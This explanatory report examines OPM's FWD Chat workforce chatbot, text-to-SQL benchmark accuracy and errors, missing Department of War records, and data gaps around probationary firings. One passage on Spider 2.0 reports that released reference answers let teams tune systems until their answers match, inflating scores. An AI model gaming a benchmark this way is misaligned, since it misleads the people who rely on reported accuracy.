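A second test is to ask the same question in different words. If "hired last year" and "joined the government in calendar year 2025" give different numbers, the panels should show why. A third is to change one filter in Table Builder and see how much the number changes.

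The panel is less helpful when the problem is in a definition. It can show that a query excluded transfers, but not that OPM may record some moves between agencies as new hires. To find that out, the user has to suspect a problem and check OPM's data dictionary.

### Reporting the data without commentary

A user can find out how many people an agency hired, but should not expect to learn why hiring fell or whether the agency has enough staff, because of Starr's rule against commentary and policy recommendations.

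The rule suits the way the tool works. OPM's records show that someone resigned in March and how long that person had worked for the government, but not whether the resignation was good for the agency. A model asked to judge that would have to rely on its training, and as with a recalled number, the user could not trace the answer to any record. The answer would also appear on an official government website, where readers could easily mistake it for OPM's position.

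OPM is less strict elsewhere on the same site. The *Workforce Changes* page attributes the fall in employment in 2025 to the administration's "workforce reshaping initiatives" and names the hiring freeze, early retirement incentives, layoffs and the Deferred Resignation Program. Under Starr's rule, FWD Chat should give the same figures without that explanation.

Some numbers are misleading without context. A user who asks for separations by month will see a huge jump in September 2025. Most people in the Deferred Resignation Program had to leave by the end of that month, but a user who doesn't know this might conclude that 100,000 people suddenly decided to quit. A chatbot with a strict rule against commentary might leave out the deadline, even though it is a fact and not a policy opinion.

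A sensible version of the rule would allow notes about the data itself, such as that accessions include transfers or that the latest month is incomplete. Users can also get some of the context by asking for a breakdown. OPM's charts put departures under the program into their own categories, with separate entries for resignations, early retirements and transfers. If FWD Chat can use the same categories, users could find out what caused the jump in September 2025 by asking for that month's separations by type.

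## How often such systems answer correctly

FedScoop's article on the launch doesn't say how often FWD Chat answers correctly, and the closest thing to a public test is a single query that Haddad repeated. The nearest evidence comes from tests of similar systems, where scores range from below 20 percent to above 90 percent, partly because some tests are much harder and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as correct.

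### How researchers score a query

The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query that a person wrote in advance. For BIRD, one of the main text-to-SQL benchmarks, *ReToolSQL* (2026) says that the tester runs both queries on the same database and accepts the answer only if the results are identical apart from row order.

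Suppose someone tests a chatbot on five questions about an invented agency:

| Question | Reference result | Chatbot's result | Identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people work there? | 9,000 | 9,000 | Yes |
| How many people did it hire in fiscal year 2026, without transfers? | 420 | 510 | No |
| What percentage of its staff are nurses? | 12 | 0.12 | No |
| What is its largest occupation? | Nurse | Nurse, 1,080 | No |
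| How many people retired in September? | 35 | 35 | Yes |

Two of the five results match, so the execution accuracy is 2 ÷ 5 × 100 = 40 percent. That seems harsh, because the chatbot's answers about nurses and the largest occupation were correct and differed only in presentation. A human grader would probably accept four of the five answers.

The rule can also mark a faulty query as correct. Suppose the last query was meant to count retirements but counted everyone who left the agency. If everyone who left that September was retiring, the number is right, but the same query will give a wrong number for any month in which somebody resigned.

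The strictness of the grading makes a big difference to the score. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,534 BIRD questions, and it scored 54.2 percent under the strict rule. When they had another model judge whether each answer was right in substance, leaving out unclear cases, the score rose to 72.9 percent. They then rebuilt the grader and ran it on the same answers, and the score rose to 82.6 percent. Two people checked ten of the grader's decisions on another benchmark and agreed with all ten, but ten is far too few to tell which version of the grader is better.

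Wrong queries also often return the right result by chance, at least in training. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained a model using software that checks whether two queries are logically equivalent. During training, the software rejected an average of 32.8 percent of the queries that had returned the right result. One query averaged the prices of single items instead of whole orders, but it returned the right result because the customer in question had never ordered more than one item at a time.

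### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a collection of 12,751 questions with reference queries. The questions cover 95 databases from more than 37 fields, including healthcare, education and hockey. The databases keep the untidy values found in real ones, and questions can come with a hint about what a term means in that database. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96 percent.

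GPT-4 scored 54.89 percent on BIRD in 2023, and the best system in July 2024 reached 71.83 percent. By September 2025, *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) led the official ranking with 81.67 percent, using a method that generates several candidate queries and selects one. Single models score somewhat lower. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80.04 percent for Google's system, about 72.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 70.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google described its result as first place, probably referring to BIRD's separate ranking for single models, where Google Cloud had earlier scored 76.13 percent.

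Spider 2.0 is meant to be closer to the work of a company's data analysts. Its 632 tasks come from real business applications, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can run to over 100 lines. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 tasks, a simple system built on OpenAI's o1-preview once scored 23.58 percent. By the end of May 2026, the top entry had reached 90.31 percent.

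That last figure is hard to trust. *ProSPy* (2026), a method with a published description, reached only 60.51 percent on the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model. XLANG Lab has released the reference answers so that developers can test their own systems. This also lets a team keep adjusting its system until the answers match, which can inflate the scores even without cheating. Zhu and Choi tested three systems based on GPT-5.2 on 135 Spider 2.0 tasks, and the systems scored between 21 and 35 percent.

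### Wrong reference answers

Many examples in both benchmarks contain errors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and had SQL experts make the final decisions. They counted an example as wrong if there was a fault in the question, the hint or the query. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8 percent) from a BIRD subset. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 tasks with public reference queries, and 76 of those (62.8 percent) had errors.

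One question in BIRD is which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Its hint equates those grades with "K-12", so the reference query also counts kindergarten, and a system that follows the question as written can be marked wrong. In four Spider 2.0 tasks, the reference query stops at the start of the end date and misses everything that happened that day.

To test how such errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 systems. Twelve scored higher. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, dropped from 56 to 52 percent. Some of its original points had come from counting duplicate items, an error also present in the reference queries. The systems' rankings before and after the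 corrections were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order).

The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu checked, so the 62.8 percent figure may no longer hold. A question can also have more than one right answer, which is a more basic problem. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that Spider 2.0's maintainers found many tasks where valid queries return different correct results. They have had to keep updating the grading as teams submit new solutions.

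Scores are considerably higher on corrected questions. Zhu and Choi used two repaired versions of the BIRD subset, one in which experts had fixed the questions, hints and reference queries, and another in which they had fixed only the queries.

| System | Everything corrected | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Choi's specially trained model | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| OpenSearch, a multi-step system using GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 82.9% |

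The trained model matches the human score of 92.96 percent, but the comparison is rough because the people answered uncorrected questions. The second row is more relevant to FWD Chat because it shows an OpenAI model with no special training for the task. Faulty questions and hints lowered that system's score by about five points, and members of the public will not word their questions more carefully than benchmark designers do.

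### General chatbots and official statistics

Someone who wants a federal workforce figure could also just ask ChatGPT. Ordinary chatbots have done badly when researchers asked them for official statistics.

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warn that such tools "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". Their test asked for a table of economic growth rates in the seven G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's latest World Economic Outlook. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, gives the details:

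| How they entered the request | Attempts | ChatGPT correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the IMF report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages are probably shares of individual growth rates, of which a full table has 56, since shares of ten attempts would all be multiples of 10 percent. Surprisingly, ChatGPT did no better in the last row, even though it had the right figures in the document. That row rests on only five attempts, and the whole test used a single request. Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes another simple experiment, in which most of the models also failed a question about UK statistics.

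In the IMF's tool, StatGPT, the language model writes a request to a statistical agency's API, which returns the number. FWD Chat works in much the same way, but uses SQL instead of an API request. The IMF says its approach retrieves the exact published figures "every time". It is plausible that StatGPT copies numbers accurately, but an exact figure can still come from the wrong data series, and the IMF's summary includes no test score for the tool.

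The low ChatGPT scores are a good reason to use FWD Chat for workforce figures instead of a general chatbot without access to the data, but they provide very little evidence about how often FWD Chat picks the right query.

### Refusals and wrong answers

A question to a tool like FWD Chat can end in a right answer, in a refusal or error message, or in a query that runs but answers a different question. Execution accuracy gives no credit for a refusal, so it treats refusals and wrong answers alike. Take two invented chatbots, each of which gets the same 100 questions:

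| | Right | Refused | Wrong | Execution accuracy | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 85 | 13 | 2 | 85% | 98% |
| Chatbot B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

Chatbot B would rank higher on a leaderboard, but a reporter on a deadline would be much better off with Chatbot A. A refusal delays the reporter by a few minutes, while a wrong number can end up in print.

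Venkat and Anjali, who work for the software company Numberz.ai, call the dangerous case the "confident wrong answer". In their example, someone asks how many of an organization's sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query runs, correctly counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site's code.

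OPM's data is easy to misread in similar ways. A query for FBI hires in fiscal year 2006 should return none, because the bureau was not yet reporting its hires.

Users are unlikely to notice such a mistake, because they usually don't already know the answer and a wrong number comes with the same kind of description and download as a right one. An explanation panel like FWD Chat's would not help in the chemical example, because the query looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the column's history.

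### Getting a chatbot to hold back

One way to reduce confident wrong answers is to have the system withhold answers it has reason to doubt. Venkat and Anjali tested a rule based on agreement. The model answers each question five times, and the system looks at how many of the results match the one it is about to show:

- If at least four of the five match (counting the answer itself) and no other check finds a problem, the user sees the answer.
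- If three match, the user sees it with a warning.
- If two or fewer match, the system withholds it.

The rule was fixed in advance and tested on 983 answers from Spider, the easier predecessor of Spider 2.0, where GPT-5.1 was right 92.6 percent of the time. The rule withheld 26 of the 73 wrong answers (35.6 percent) and about 80 of the right ones (8.8 percent). Answers that passed without a warning were right 95.7 percent of the time, but about 30 of them were wrong.

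On BIRD, where GPT-5.1 made many more mistakes, the same rule blocked about 153 wrong answers and 92 right ones. This result somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because Venkat and Anjali designed it using those same answers. The more accurate a chatbot already is, the more right answers such a rule blocks for each mistake it stops. If FWD Chat is right most of the time, a visible warning would probably serve users better than a refusal.

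The agreement rule, like voting among drafts, can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Venkat and Anjali conclude that such cases need checks based on definitions from people who know the data. OPM is well placed to write those definitions, since it already publishes a data dictionary.

Their company's original rule, which they had set out to audit, did much worse on BIRD. It withheld 35.7 percent of right answers and only 43.7 percent of wrong ones. Much of the problem came from commentary. The company had instructed the model to add comparisons and interpretation to its answers, and the rule counted any remark that the data didn't support against the answer. The model did make such remarks, but answers containing them were right about as often as the rest. Starr's ban on commentary in FWD Chat should keep unsupported remarks out of the descriptions, but these results give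 no reason to think it makes the numbers more accurate.

The same audit shows that testing a safeguard with planted errors can overstate how well it works. When Venkat and Anjali planted errors in correct answers, the original rule stopped between 70 and 100 percent of them, depending on the kind of error. It stopped a much smaller share of the model's own mistakes.

Another approach is to ask the user what they meant. Zhu and Choi attributed 69 percent of their best model's remaining failures to ambiguity, where the model had chosen a valid reading of the question but not the one in the reference. A more capable model would not fix those cases, but asking the user a short question might. The *BIRD-INTERACT* benchmark tests this approach with 600 ambiguous tasks that have follow-up requests, and lets the system question a simulated user before it writes the query.

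It is unclear whether FWD Chat ever asks users to clarify their questions. FedScoop mentions suggested follow-up questions, but those come after an answer. Asking for clarification every time would be tiresome, and for a narrow subject it is simpler to choose the most likely interpretation and state it in the answer, as in "From October 2025 through September 2026, including transfers, agencies hired…" A user who wanted the calendar year would see the problem at once, without opening the panel.

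### How far the results apply to FWD Chat

FWD Chat's task is easier in most technical respects than those in these tests. BIRD's databases cover dozens of unrelated subjects, while OPM's three datasets cover a single subject and have few columns and documented fields. FWD Chat queries one table at a time, so it avoids mistakes in combining tables. Its model, GPT-5.6, is also newer than the OpenAI models tested above.

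GPT-5.1 scored 92.6 percent on Spider, across 20 databases and without hints. It would be surprising if FWD Chat did worse on clearly worded questions that one of OPM's datasets can answer. Spider 2.0 is a poor comparison because its questions can require 100 lines of SQL, and few people are likely to ask OPM's chatbot for anything that complex.

The questions put to FWD Chat are harder than those in benchmarks. People who write benchmark questions have the database in front of them, so they tend to ask for things it contains. Most members of the public don't know what the data contains, and a question like the one about hiring "last year" has no single right answer until somebody decides what the question means. FWD Chat's accuracy on questions like that depends at least as much on the definitions in OPM's instructions to the model as on the model's skill with SQL.

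Benchmarks also contain few unanswerable questions. Zhu and Choi found that 1.5 percent of the BIRD training questions they checked could not be answered from the database, and removed those questions. The share is surely higher for a public chatbot, whose users will ask about race, contractors and why people quit. A system should decline to answer those questions, but a high score on BIRD is no evidence that it will.

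OPM could estimate how often FWD Chat answers correctly with a fairly small test. It could draw 200 questions that users have asked, have two analysts agree on the right response to each (including "the data can't answer this"), and count right answers, refusals and wrong answers separately. If FWD Chat got 184 right, its estimated accuracy would be 92 percent, give or take about four points. OPM could rerun the same questions after every update to see whether the chatbot was improving.

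## The missing Department of War records

Even a correct query returns the wrong total if some records are missing. This happened to the Department of War's civilian staff figures in the summer of 2026, and a smaller gap appeared in November, after FWD Chat had opened to the public.

### The June 2026 data

OPM published the June data on 5 August without the files from some of the department's data providers. Providers are organizations that submit personnel records to OPM, often for others as well as themselves. The error tables in OPM's *Data Quality* show, for example, that the Defense Logistics Agency submits records for the Defense Contract Management Agency, and that the Department of Agriculture does so for the Department of Housing and Urban Development. A single late file can therefore leave data missing for many organizations.

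The June gap covered 33 of the Department of War's components, meaning its agencies, commands and offices. OPM attributed it to "a change in data processing" at the department, without giving details. It took two months to fill:

| Release date | What OPM did with the June head count | Records still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Published it for the first time | About 83,000 |
| 2 September | Added 77,743 records | About 6,211 |
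| 7 October | Added the rest | None |

The September figures add up to 83,954, so OPM's first estimate was slightly low. Its first list of affected components, from August, also left out one of the 11 components still missing records in September.

A user who asked in August how many civilians the department employed in June would have got a total about 12 percent too low. The error was about as large as the department's real losses under the Trump administration's downsizing. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the GAO found the department's civilian workforce fell by 82,940 between December 2024 and January 2026, from 778,188 to 695,248. A user who compared May with June in August would have seen a second apparent loss of about that size in one month.

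The department's records of hires and departures were also incomplete. On 2 September, OPM was still missing Dynamics files for June and July from one provider. On 7 October, it wrote that the department's Dynamics records met the expected counts for 2026, which implies that those files had arrived.

FWD Chat opened that same day, so its first users had a complete June head count. The timing was good for OPM, but the advantage lasted only four weeks.

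### The September 2026 data

The September data came out on 4 November with two new gaps:

- **Head counts.** About 10,000 Status records are missing from the Army's submission. They belong to 58 components, of which 52 have Army codes. The other six belong to other parts of the department.
- **Personnel actions.** About 1,700 Dynamics records are missing because OPM did not receive the second of two September files from the Defense Logistics Agency. They cover 52 components, none of them with an Army code.

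The 1,700 missing actions have little effect on government-wide figures. OPM reports a net loss of 258,108 employees since January 2025, and that number would change by less than 1 percent even if all the missing actions were departures.

The missing head count records matter more, though how much depends on the question. OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition* lists 2,017,021 federal employees in September, with 33.2 percent of them, or about 670,000, at the Department of War. The nearest available figure for the Army is an older one, 198,448 in December 2025, from Pew Research Center's *How much have certain federal departments and agencies shrunk?*, which uses OPM's data.

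| Group | Approximate head count | 10,000 records as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole federal workforce | 2,017,000 | 0.5% |
| Department of War | 670,000 | 1.5% |
| Army | 198,000 | 5% |

The Army's true share is probably a little under 5 percent, since some of the missing records belong to other parts of the department.

Missing records distort averages much less than counts. If 5 percent of the Army's records are missing and those employees earn 10 percent less than the rest, the Army's reported average salary is only about 0.5 percent too high.

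The missing records are from September, the last month of the fiscal year, and analysts often compare the end of one fiscal year with the end of the next. Until OPM adds the records, such comparisons will exaggerate the Army's losses in fiscal year 2026. As of 24 November, OPM's website still had a notice that the September data was incomplete. OPM has released new data in the first week of each month since July, so the December release may fill the gap.

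### A false fall in Army employment

Suppose a reporter asked FWD Chat in mid-November how Army employment changed between August and September. A correct query, with simplified column names, might be:

```
SELECT month, COUNT(*)
FROM employment
WHERE agency = 'Department of the Army'
  AND month IN (202608, 202609)
GROUP BY month
```

The query counts the Army's records in each of the two months. It uses the right dataset, agency and dates, but it would show a fall of around 10,000 even if nobody had left.

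The next table compares the apparent fall with the real change in four invented cases. For simplicity, it treats all 10,000 missing records as the Army's.

| Real change in September | Change in the data | Share of the apparent fall due to missing records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more employees | 9,000 fewer | All of it |
| No change | 10,000 fewer | All of it |
| 2,000 fewer | 12,000 fewer | 83% |
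| 10,000 fewer | 20,000 fewer | 50% |

The third case is closest to recent experience. According to Pew Research Center, the Army had 24,383 fewer civilian employees in December 2025 than a year earlier, an average loss of about 2,000 a month. A sudden fall of 12,000 would look like a new round of cuts, which many readers would find easy to believe after 2025.

Breaking the figures down by component may not expose the problem. The missing records average about 170 per component, so many offices would look only somewhat smaller. The June gap averaged about 2,500 per component and should have been easier to spot, because some organizations probably disappeared from the data almost entirely.

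Hires and departures provide a better check. No Army component is on OPM's list of missing September Dynamics records, so the reporter can estimate the September head count from the August one:

1. Ask for the Army's head count at the end of August. Say it is 198,000.
2. Ask how many people joined the Army's civilian workforce in September, including transfers from other agencies. Say it is 900.
3. Ask how many left, including transfers out. Say it is 1,400.
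4. Calculate 198,000 + 900 − 1,400 = 197,500.

If the September data shows 187,500, about 10,000 people are missing from it with no record of their departure. The two methods will never match exactly, partly because agencies file some personnel actions late, but late filing is unlikely to explain a difference of 10,000.

### How OPM reports gaps

OPM could avoid most of these gaps by waiting for every file, but in June that would have held back the records of about two million people for two months because of the missing 4 percent. Publishing on time seems better, as long as users find out what is missing. OPM tells them in several places, each of which has limits.

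The release notes are the most useful source. They list the affected months, feeds and components and give an approximate number of missing records, but don't break that number down by component, so a user can't correct the figure for a single Army command. They identify components only by codes such as ARTC or DD83, which most readers would have to look up.

An "Incomplete Data" banner on the main data pages warns that some September data from the Department of War is missing and that data from other departments is unaffected. The banner links to the notes but doesn't mention the Army or give the number of missing records.

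The missing-files chart on OPM's data quality page shows the percentage of files OPM received each month, and a table view lists the missing files by provider. These help find old gaps, but the percentage is a poor measure of how many people's records are missing, because one file could hold a few dozen records or tens of thousands.

The same page lists the results of OPM's automated checks by agency, including important data fields in which more than 3 percent of an agency's records failed a check. The checks cover only the records that OPM received, so an agency could pass all of them even if half its staff were missing from the data.

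High error rates in the list can also be misleading. One Department of Veterans Affairs office had an error rate of 100 percent in November 2024, but it had submitted only two records. In August 2026, 69 of 71 personnel actions from the Interior Department's Marine Minerals Administration failed because their agency code, IN27, was invalid. OPM retired that code on 2 September and reinstated it two weeks later, so the fault may well have been in OPM's list of codes rather than the agency's records.

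### Whether FWD Chat warns its users

It is unclear whether FWD Chat mentions missing records in its answers. Neither OPM's release notes nor the FedScoop article on the launch describes any such warning.

The site's home page, OPM's *Federal workforce data, open to everyone*, shows the general banner above the box for questions to FWD Chat, so some users will see it before they ask anything. But a user who asks about the Army there may not realize that the notice applies, and someone who later receives the exported table by email won't see the banner.

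The "How was this generated?" panel can't reveal the problem on its own, even if it shows the exact SQL, because a query specifies which records to count but not how many there should have been.

OPM should be able to add a warning to the answer fairly easily, because it already lists each gap by month, feed and component. Its software could compare that list with the query's dates and agency, then attach a sentence such as "The September 2026 data is missing about 10,000 records, mostly from the Army."

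### How revisions change past answers

In the June case, the same correct query would have returned three different totals on 10 August, 10 September and 10 October, because OPM added records between those dates.

Haddad published her comparison of January-to-August hiring on 28 October, after the gaps in the summer records had been filled. If she had run it in early September, missing records would have made the department's June and July hiring look lower than it was.

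A new version number doesn't always mean that the counts have changed. On 7 October OPM reissued all its monthly employment, accessions and separations files back to January 2010, nearly 600 of them, to improve the information about bargaining units (the groups of employees that a union represents). A head count from an older version may still be correct, but the only way to be sure is to run the query on both versions.

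### Citing a figure so that others can reproduce it

To reproduce a figure, another person needs to know which data it came from and how the user counted it. A good citation therefore includes:

- the dataset and the data month
- the file's version number and publication date
- the query, or at least the measure and all the filters
- any gap that OPM had announced at the time

OPM doesn't mention file versions in its description of the FWD Chat panel, so users may have to look up the version on the OPM downloads page. It's best to do this on the day they ask the question, because the current version can change. The publication dates on that page can also differ from those in the release notes. For example, the August employment file is dated 4 October, but OPM announced the August data on 7 October.

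A reader can then request the same file through the OPM API, which can search for a particular version as well as the current one. This suggests that OPM keeps old versions available, but it doesn't promise to, so anyone who publishes an important figure should save a copy of the file.

A figure that covers a longer period, such as a count of hires over a year, can draw on twelve monthly files, each with its own version number. Giving the date of the query and stating that it used the versions current on that day is simpler than listing every version. The API can list all files published on or before a given date, so a reader can work out which versions those were.

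For the Army example, a full citation might read:

> The counts cover records with the agency "Department of the Army" in OPM's Federal Workforce Data employment files for August 2026 (version 1, published 4 October 2026) and September 2026 (version 1, published 4 November 2026). They came from FWD Chat on 16 November 2026, and the SQL was saved. OPM reported about 10,000 missing Status records for September, mostly from the Army.

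## Questions the published data cannot answer

The Army's missing September records should reach OPM in a later submission, but some questions will stay unanswered even after every file arrives. Bernhard Kluger, the former OPM official, gave FedScoop the example of how many probationary employees agencies terminated in 2025. FWD Chat could not answer that question, although these firings were among the most disputed job cuts of the year.

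### Probation and the mass dismissals of early 2025

Probationary employees are in a trial period after joining the government or becoming a supervisor or manager. The period generally lasts one or two years, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), and employees have weaker protection against dismissal until it ends. Before 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep an employee had to consider whether their performance and conduct were unsatisfactory. An April 2025 executive order let agencies also consider their own needs and goals. It also requires an agency to certify, in the last 30 days of the period, that keeping the employee would benefit the government.

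The dismissals began before that order. On 20 January 2025, OPM told agencies to identify their probationary employees within four days and decide whom to keep. Megerian and Price (2025) reported for the Associated Press that on 13 February the administration ordered agencies to lay off nearly all probationary employees without civil service protection. The next day, agency personnel chiefs received an email request to finish by 17 February and spare only employees critical to their agency's mission.

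Unions and states sued. In March, OPM revised its guidance to say that it "has not directed, and is not directing" agencies to take specific performance-based actions against probationary employees. Federal courts in California and Maryland ordered about 20 agencies to take dismissed employees back, but the Supreme Court blocked the California order on 8 April, and an appeals court suspended the Maryland one.

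In September 2025 the California judge, William Alsup, found that OPM had no authority to order the firings, which affected about 25,000 people, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Alsup didn't give them their jobs back, though some had returned to work during the case. He required the government to tell each fired worker that OPM had directed the firing and that poor performance or misconduct was not the reason. The government's appeal was still open in June 2026.

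### How many people agencies fired

GAO has published the most useful counts of people terminated during probation. For its February report, *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), GAO asked the 24 major federal agencies how many they had terminated. A June update with the same title (2026) extended the count to the rest of the year. GAO's separate report on probation instead used OPM's public data for 11 agencies with health or safety missions.

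| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup's ruling, as reported by the Economic Policy Institute | About 25,000 | Employees whom agencies fired under OPM's directive |
| GAO, February 2026 | 4,495 | Terminations during probation at 23 agencies, January to June 2025 |
| GAO, 17 June 2026 | 6,697 | Terminations during probation at 22 agencies, January 2025 to 10 January 2026 |
| GAO, 9 June 2026 | 9,403 | All involuntary departures of probationary employees at 11 agencies in 2025, including layoffs and expired appointments |

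The best answer to Kluger's question is 6,697, because it comes from agencies' own personnel records and counts only terminations during probation. The count is somewhat incomplete because the Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development didn't supply data for the full year and GAO didn't ask smaller agencies.

It is also far below the figure in Alsup's ruling. Reinstatements probably explain much of the difference, though GAO doesn't reconcile the numbers. If an agency rehired someone, the original firing should still be in its count. But agencies may instead have cancelled the firings, which would remove them from the count, or recorded them in some other way. The Department of Agriculture, the lead defendant in the Maryland case, started the year with about 20,000 probationary employees and reported only 42 terminations during probation from January to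 March 2025.

The question "How many people did agencies terminate?" has at least two reasonable meanings. The larger number is the better starting point for counting people who received a dismissal notice in early 2025, while the smaller one is closer to the number of firings that remained on record.

Most probationary employees who left in 2025 resigned or retired. At the 11 agencies, about 53,000 probationary employees left, or 19 percent, compared with 15 percent of all staff. GAO classes 78.6 percent of those departures as voluntary, including deferred resignations. Some of these employees may have quit because they expected to be fired, but the records don't include reasons for leaving.

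### Estimating the number from published fields

Agencies record each departure with a standard government-wide code. According to GAO, code 385 means a termination during a probationary or trial period, and code 356 means a termination in a layoff. A query that counted code 385 would answer Kluger's question without combining tables.

The public separations files don't appear to include that code. The *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*, which describes files with data up to November 2025, lists nine broad separation categories, such as "Quit", "Termination" and "Other". "Termination" may not cover every firing. In the March 2025 files, OPM had moved performance firings into "other separations", a change the Partnership for Public Service complained about, and the guide doesn't specify which category they were put in afterwards.

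That leaves two rough substitutes:

- **A service test.** Count terminations of people with less than a year of federal service.
- **A tenure test.** Count involuntary departures of people in the "tenure group" for conditional appointments and probationary or trial periods.

GAO used the second method for its count of 9,403, after OPM added data on probationary employees to the FWD site in March 2026. But OPM defines tenure as an employee's retention group in a layoff, based on the type of appointment, and never meant it to record who is on probation. In 2025, a new permanent employee in the competitive service usually held a conditional appointment for three years, well beyond a one-year probation.

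The next table applies both tests to six invented people.

| Person | Fired during probation? | Service test counts them? | Tenure test counts them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New analyst, fired after six months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New accountant with two earlier years as a temporary employee, fired after five months | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employee of 15 years, fired in the first year as a manager | Yes | No | Probably not |
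| Seasonal firefighter whose four-month appointment expired | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer who finished probation last year, laid off | No | No | Yes |
| New clerk who resigned after a warning of dismissal | No | No | No |

Agencies fired three of these people during probation. The service test identifies two people, one of them wrongly. The tenure test identifies three, the right total, but it wrongly includes the engineer and omits the manager.

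Seasonal workers alone could make the service test unreliable. Between early October 2025 and early January 2026, Agriculture recorded 1,643 terminations and removals outside probation, a category that includes expired temporary appointments. At most 24 of the department's 3,260 departures were firings during probation, because GAO's other categories account for the remaining 3,236. Some of the 1,643 had probably worked enough earlier seasons to fall outside a one-year limit, but the test could still overcount probationary firings many times over.

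The tenure test does better, but not well. It counted 9,403 departures at 11 agencies, about 2,700 more than the total number of terminations during probation reported by 22 agencies, including those 11. If the two sources are consistent, at least 29 percent of the departures it counted were not terminations during probation.

The tenure data are also somewhat doubtful. For Agriculture at the end of December 2024, GAO's report on probation gives 19,884 employees in the group, and its workforce update eight days later gives 23,691. Both figures come from the FWD site and both reports give the same total workforce, but neither explains the difference. The two reports agree exactly for the Department of Commerce.

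Changes to the tenure codes may also complicate future estimates. On 4 November 2026, OPM revised three codes and retired a fourth, so the same code may not describe the same group of employees before and after that date.

### Where the obstacle lies

The main obstacle to an exact count of firings during probation is that the published file contains only broad categories. Agencies already send OPM records with a code for these firings, but even a more capable chatbot couldn't recover that code from the published file. OPM could fix this by publishing the code or adding a separate category for them.

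GAO could not use the underlying records to separate new hires from newly appointed managers, or to tell how many of the people agencies hired in 2025 were returning after a separation. OPM could publish the number of recorded firings, but working out how many people ended up without a federal job would take more work.

It is less clear why FWD Chat couldn't offer an estimate. GAO used the FWD site to break down departures of probationary employees by type, agency and state, which strongly suggests that the public separations data now includes tenure. If FWD Chat can query that field, part of the problem is in the chatbot. The model may not have connected the word "probationary" with a column about tenure, and a line in its instructions could correct that. If the field is available only elsewhere on the site, the chatbot lacked the data to make an estimate. OPM's public descriptions of the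 tool don't make clear whether it can query the field.

### The demographic fields OPM removed

The FWD site cannot show how many women left the government in 2025 because it has no data on gender, race and national origin, ethnicity, or disability status. FedScope, the older site, included these fields. OPM says it left them out of the FWD site to comply with executive orders and memos.

Three orders that President Trump signed in January 2025 are probably the most relevant. Executive Order 14151 ended federal diversity, equity and inclusion programs and barred agencies from considering diversity goals in employment. Executive Order 14173 directed agencies to end preferences and mandates that it described as discriminatory and illegal. Executive Order 14168 directed the government to recognize two sexes and to use the word "sex" instead of "gender". The administration argues that diversity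 programs were themselves discriminatory and that federal employment should depend on merit.

That is an argument against treating employees differently, but it does not obviously rule out counting them by race or sex. Such statistics can reveal discrimination against any group, including those the administration believes diversity programs harmed. The order on gender could explain a new column heading, but it hardly explains why the site has no column for sex.

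The timing makes the loss worse for data users, because the workforce shrank by more than a quarter of a million people after January 2025 and the public files can't show whether the cuts fell more heavily on women, Black employees or disabled people. The old files allowed at least some of this analysis. OPM's *FedScope Separations Cubes* lists gender among the characteristics users could use to break down departures.

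Copies of some of the removed data survive. Data Rescue Project's *Fedscope Datasets from OPM*, part of a volunteer effort to preserve federal data, links to files that archivists copied from FedScope between 28 March and 15 April 2025. The files include data on race and ethnicity, and on disability by race, for September 2024. They are a good baseline from before the cuts, but they can't show who left afterwards.

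Someone who needs newer figures could file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, but the response may be slow. Shaw (2026), in *Getting a simple FOIA request from OPM shouldn’t be this hard*, describes unanswered inboxes, broken portals and waits of several months after OPM cut its public records staff.

### Data on the website but not in the chatbot

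Starr told FedScoop that FWD Chat doesn't yet include the data behind a few of OPM's interactive charts, such as those on administrative leave and federal recruitment, because OPM doesn't publish that data at record level.

FWD Chat can't answer questions about leave hours or recruitment, which fits how OPM organizes its files. The downloadable record-level data comes from the Status and Dynamics feeds, while leave hours come from the Payroll feed and recruitment figures come from USAJOBS, the government's job advertisement site. Telework hours also come from Payroll, so FWD Chat probably can't answer questions about telework either.

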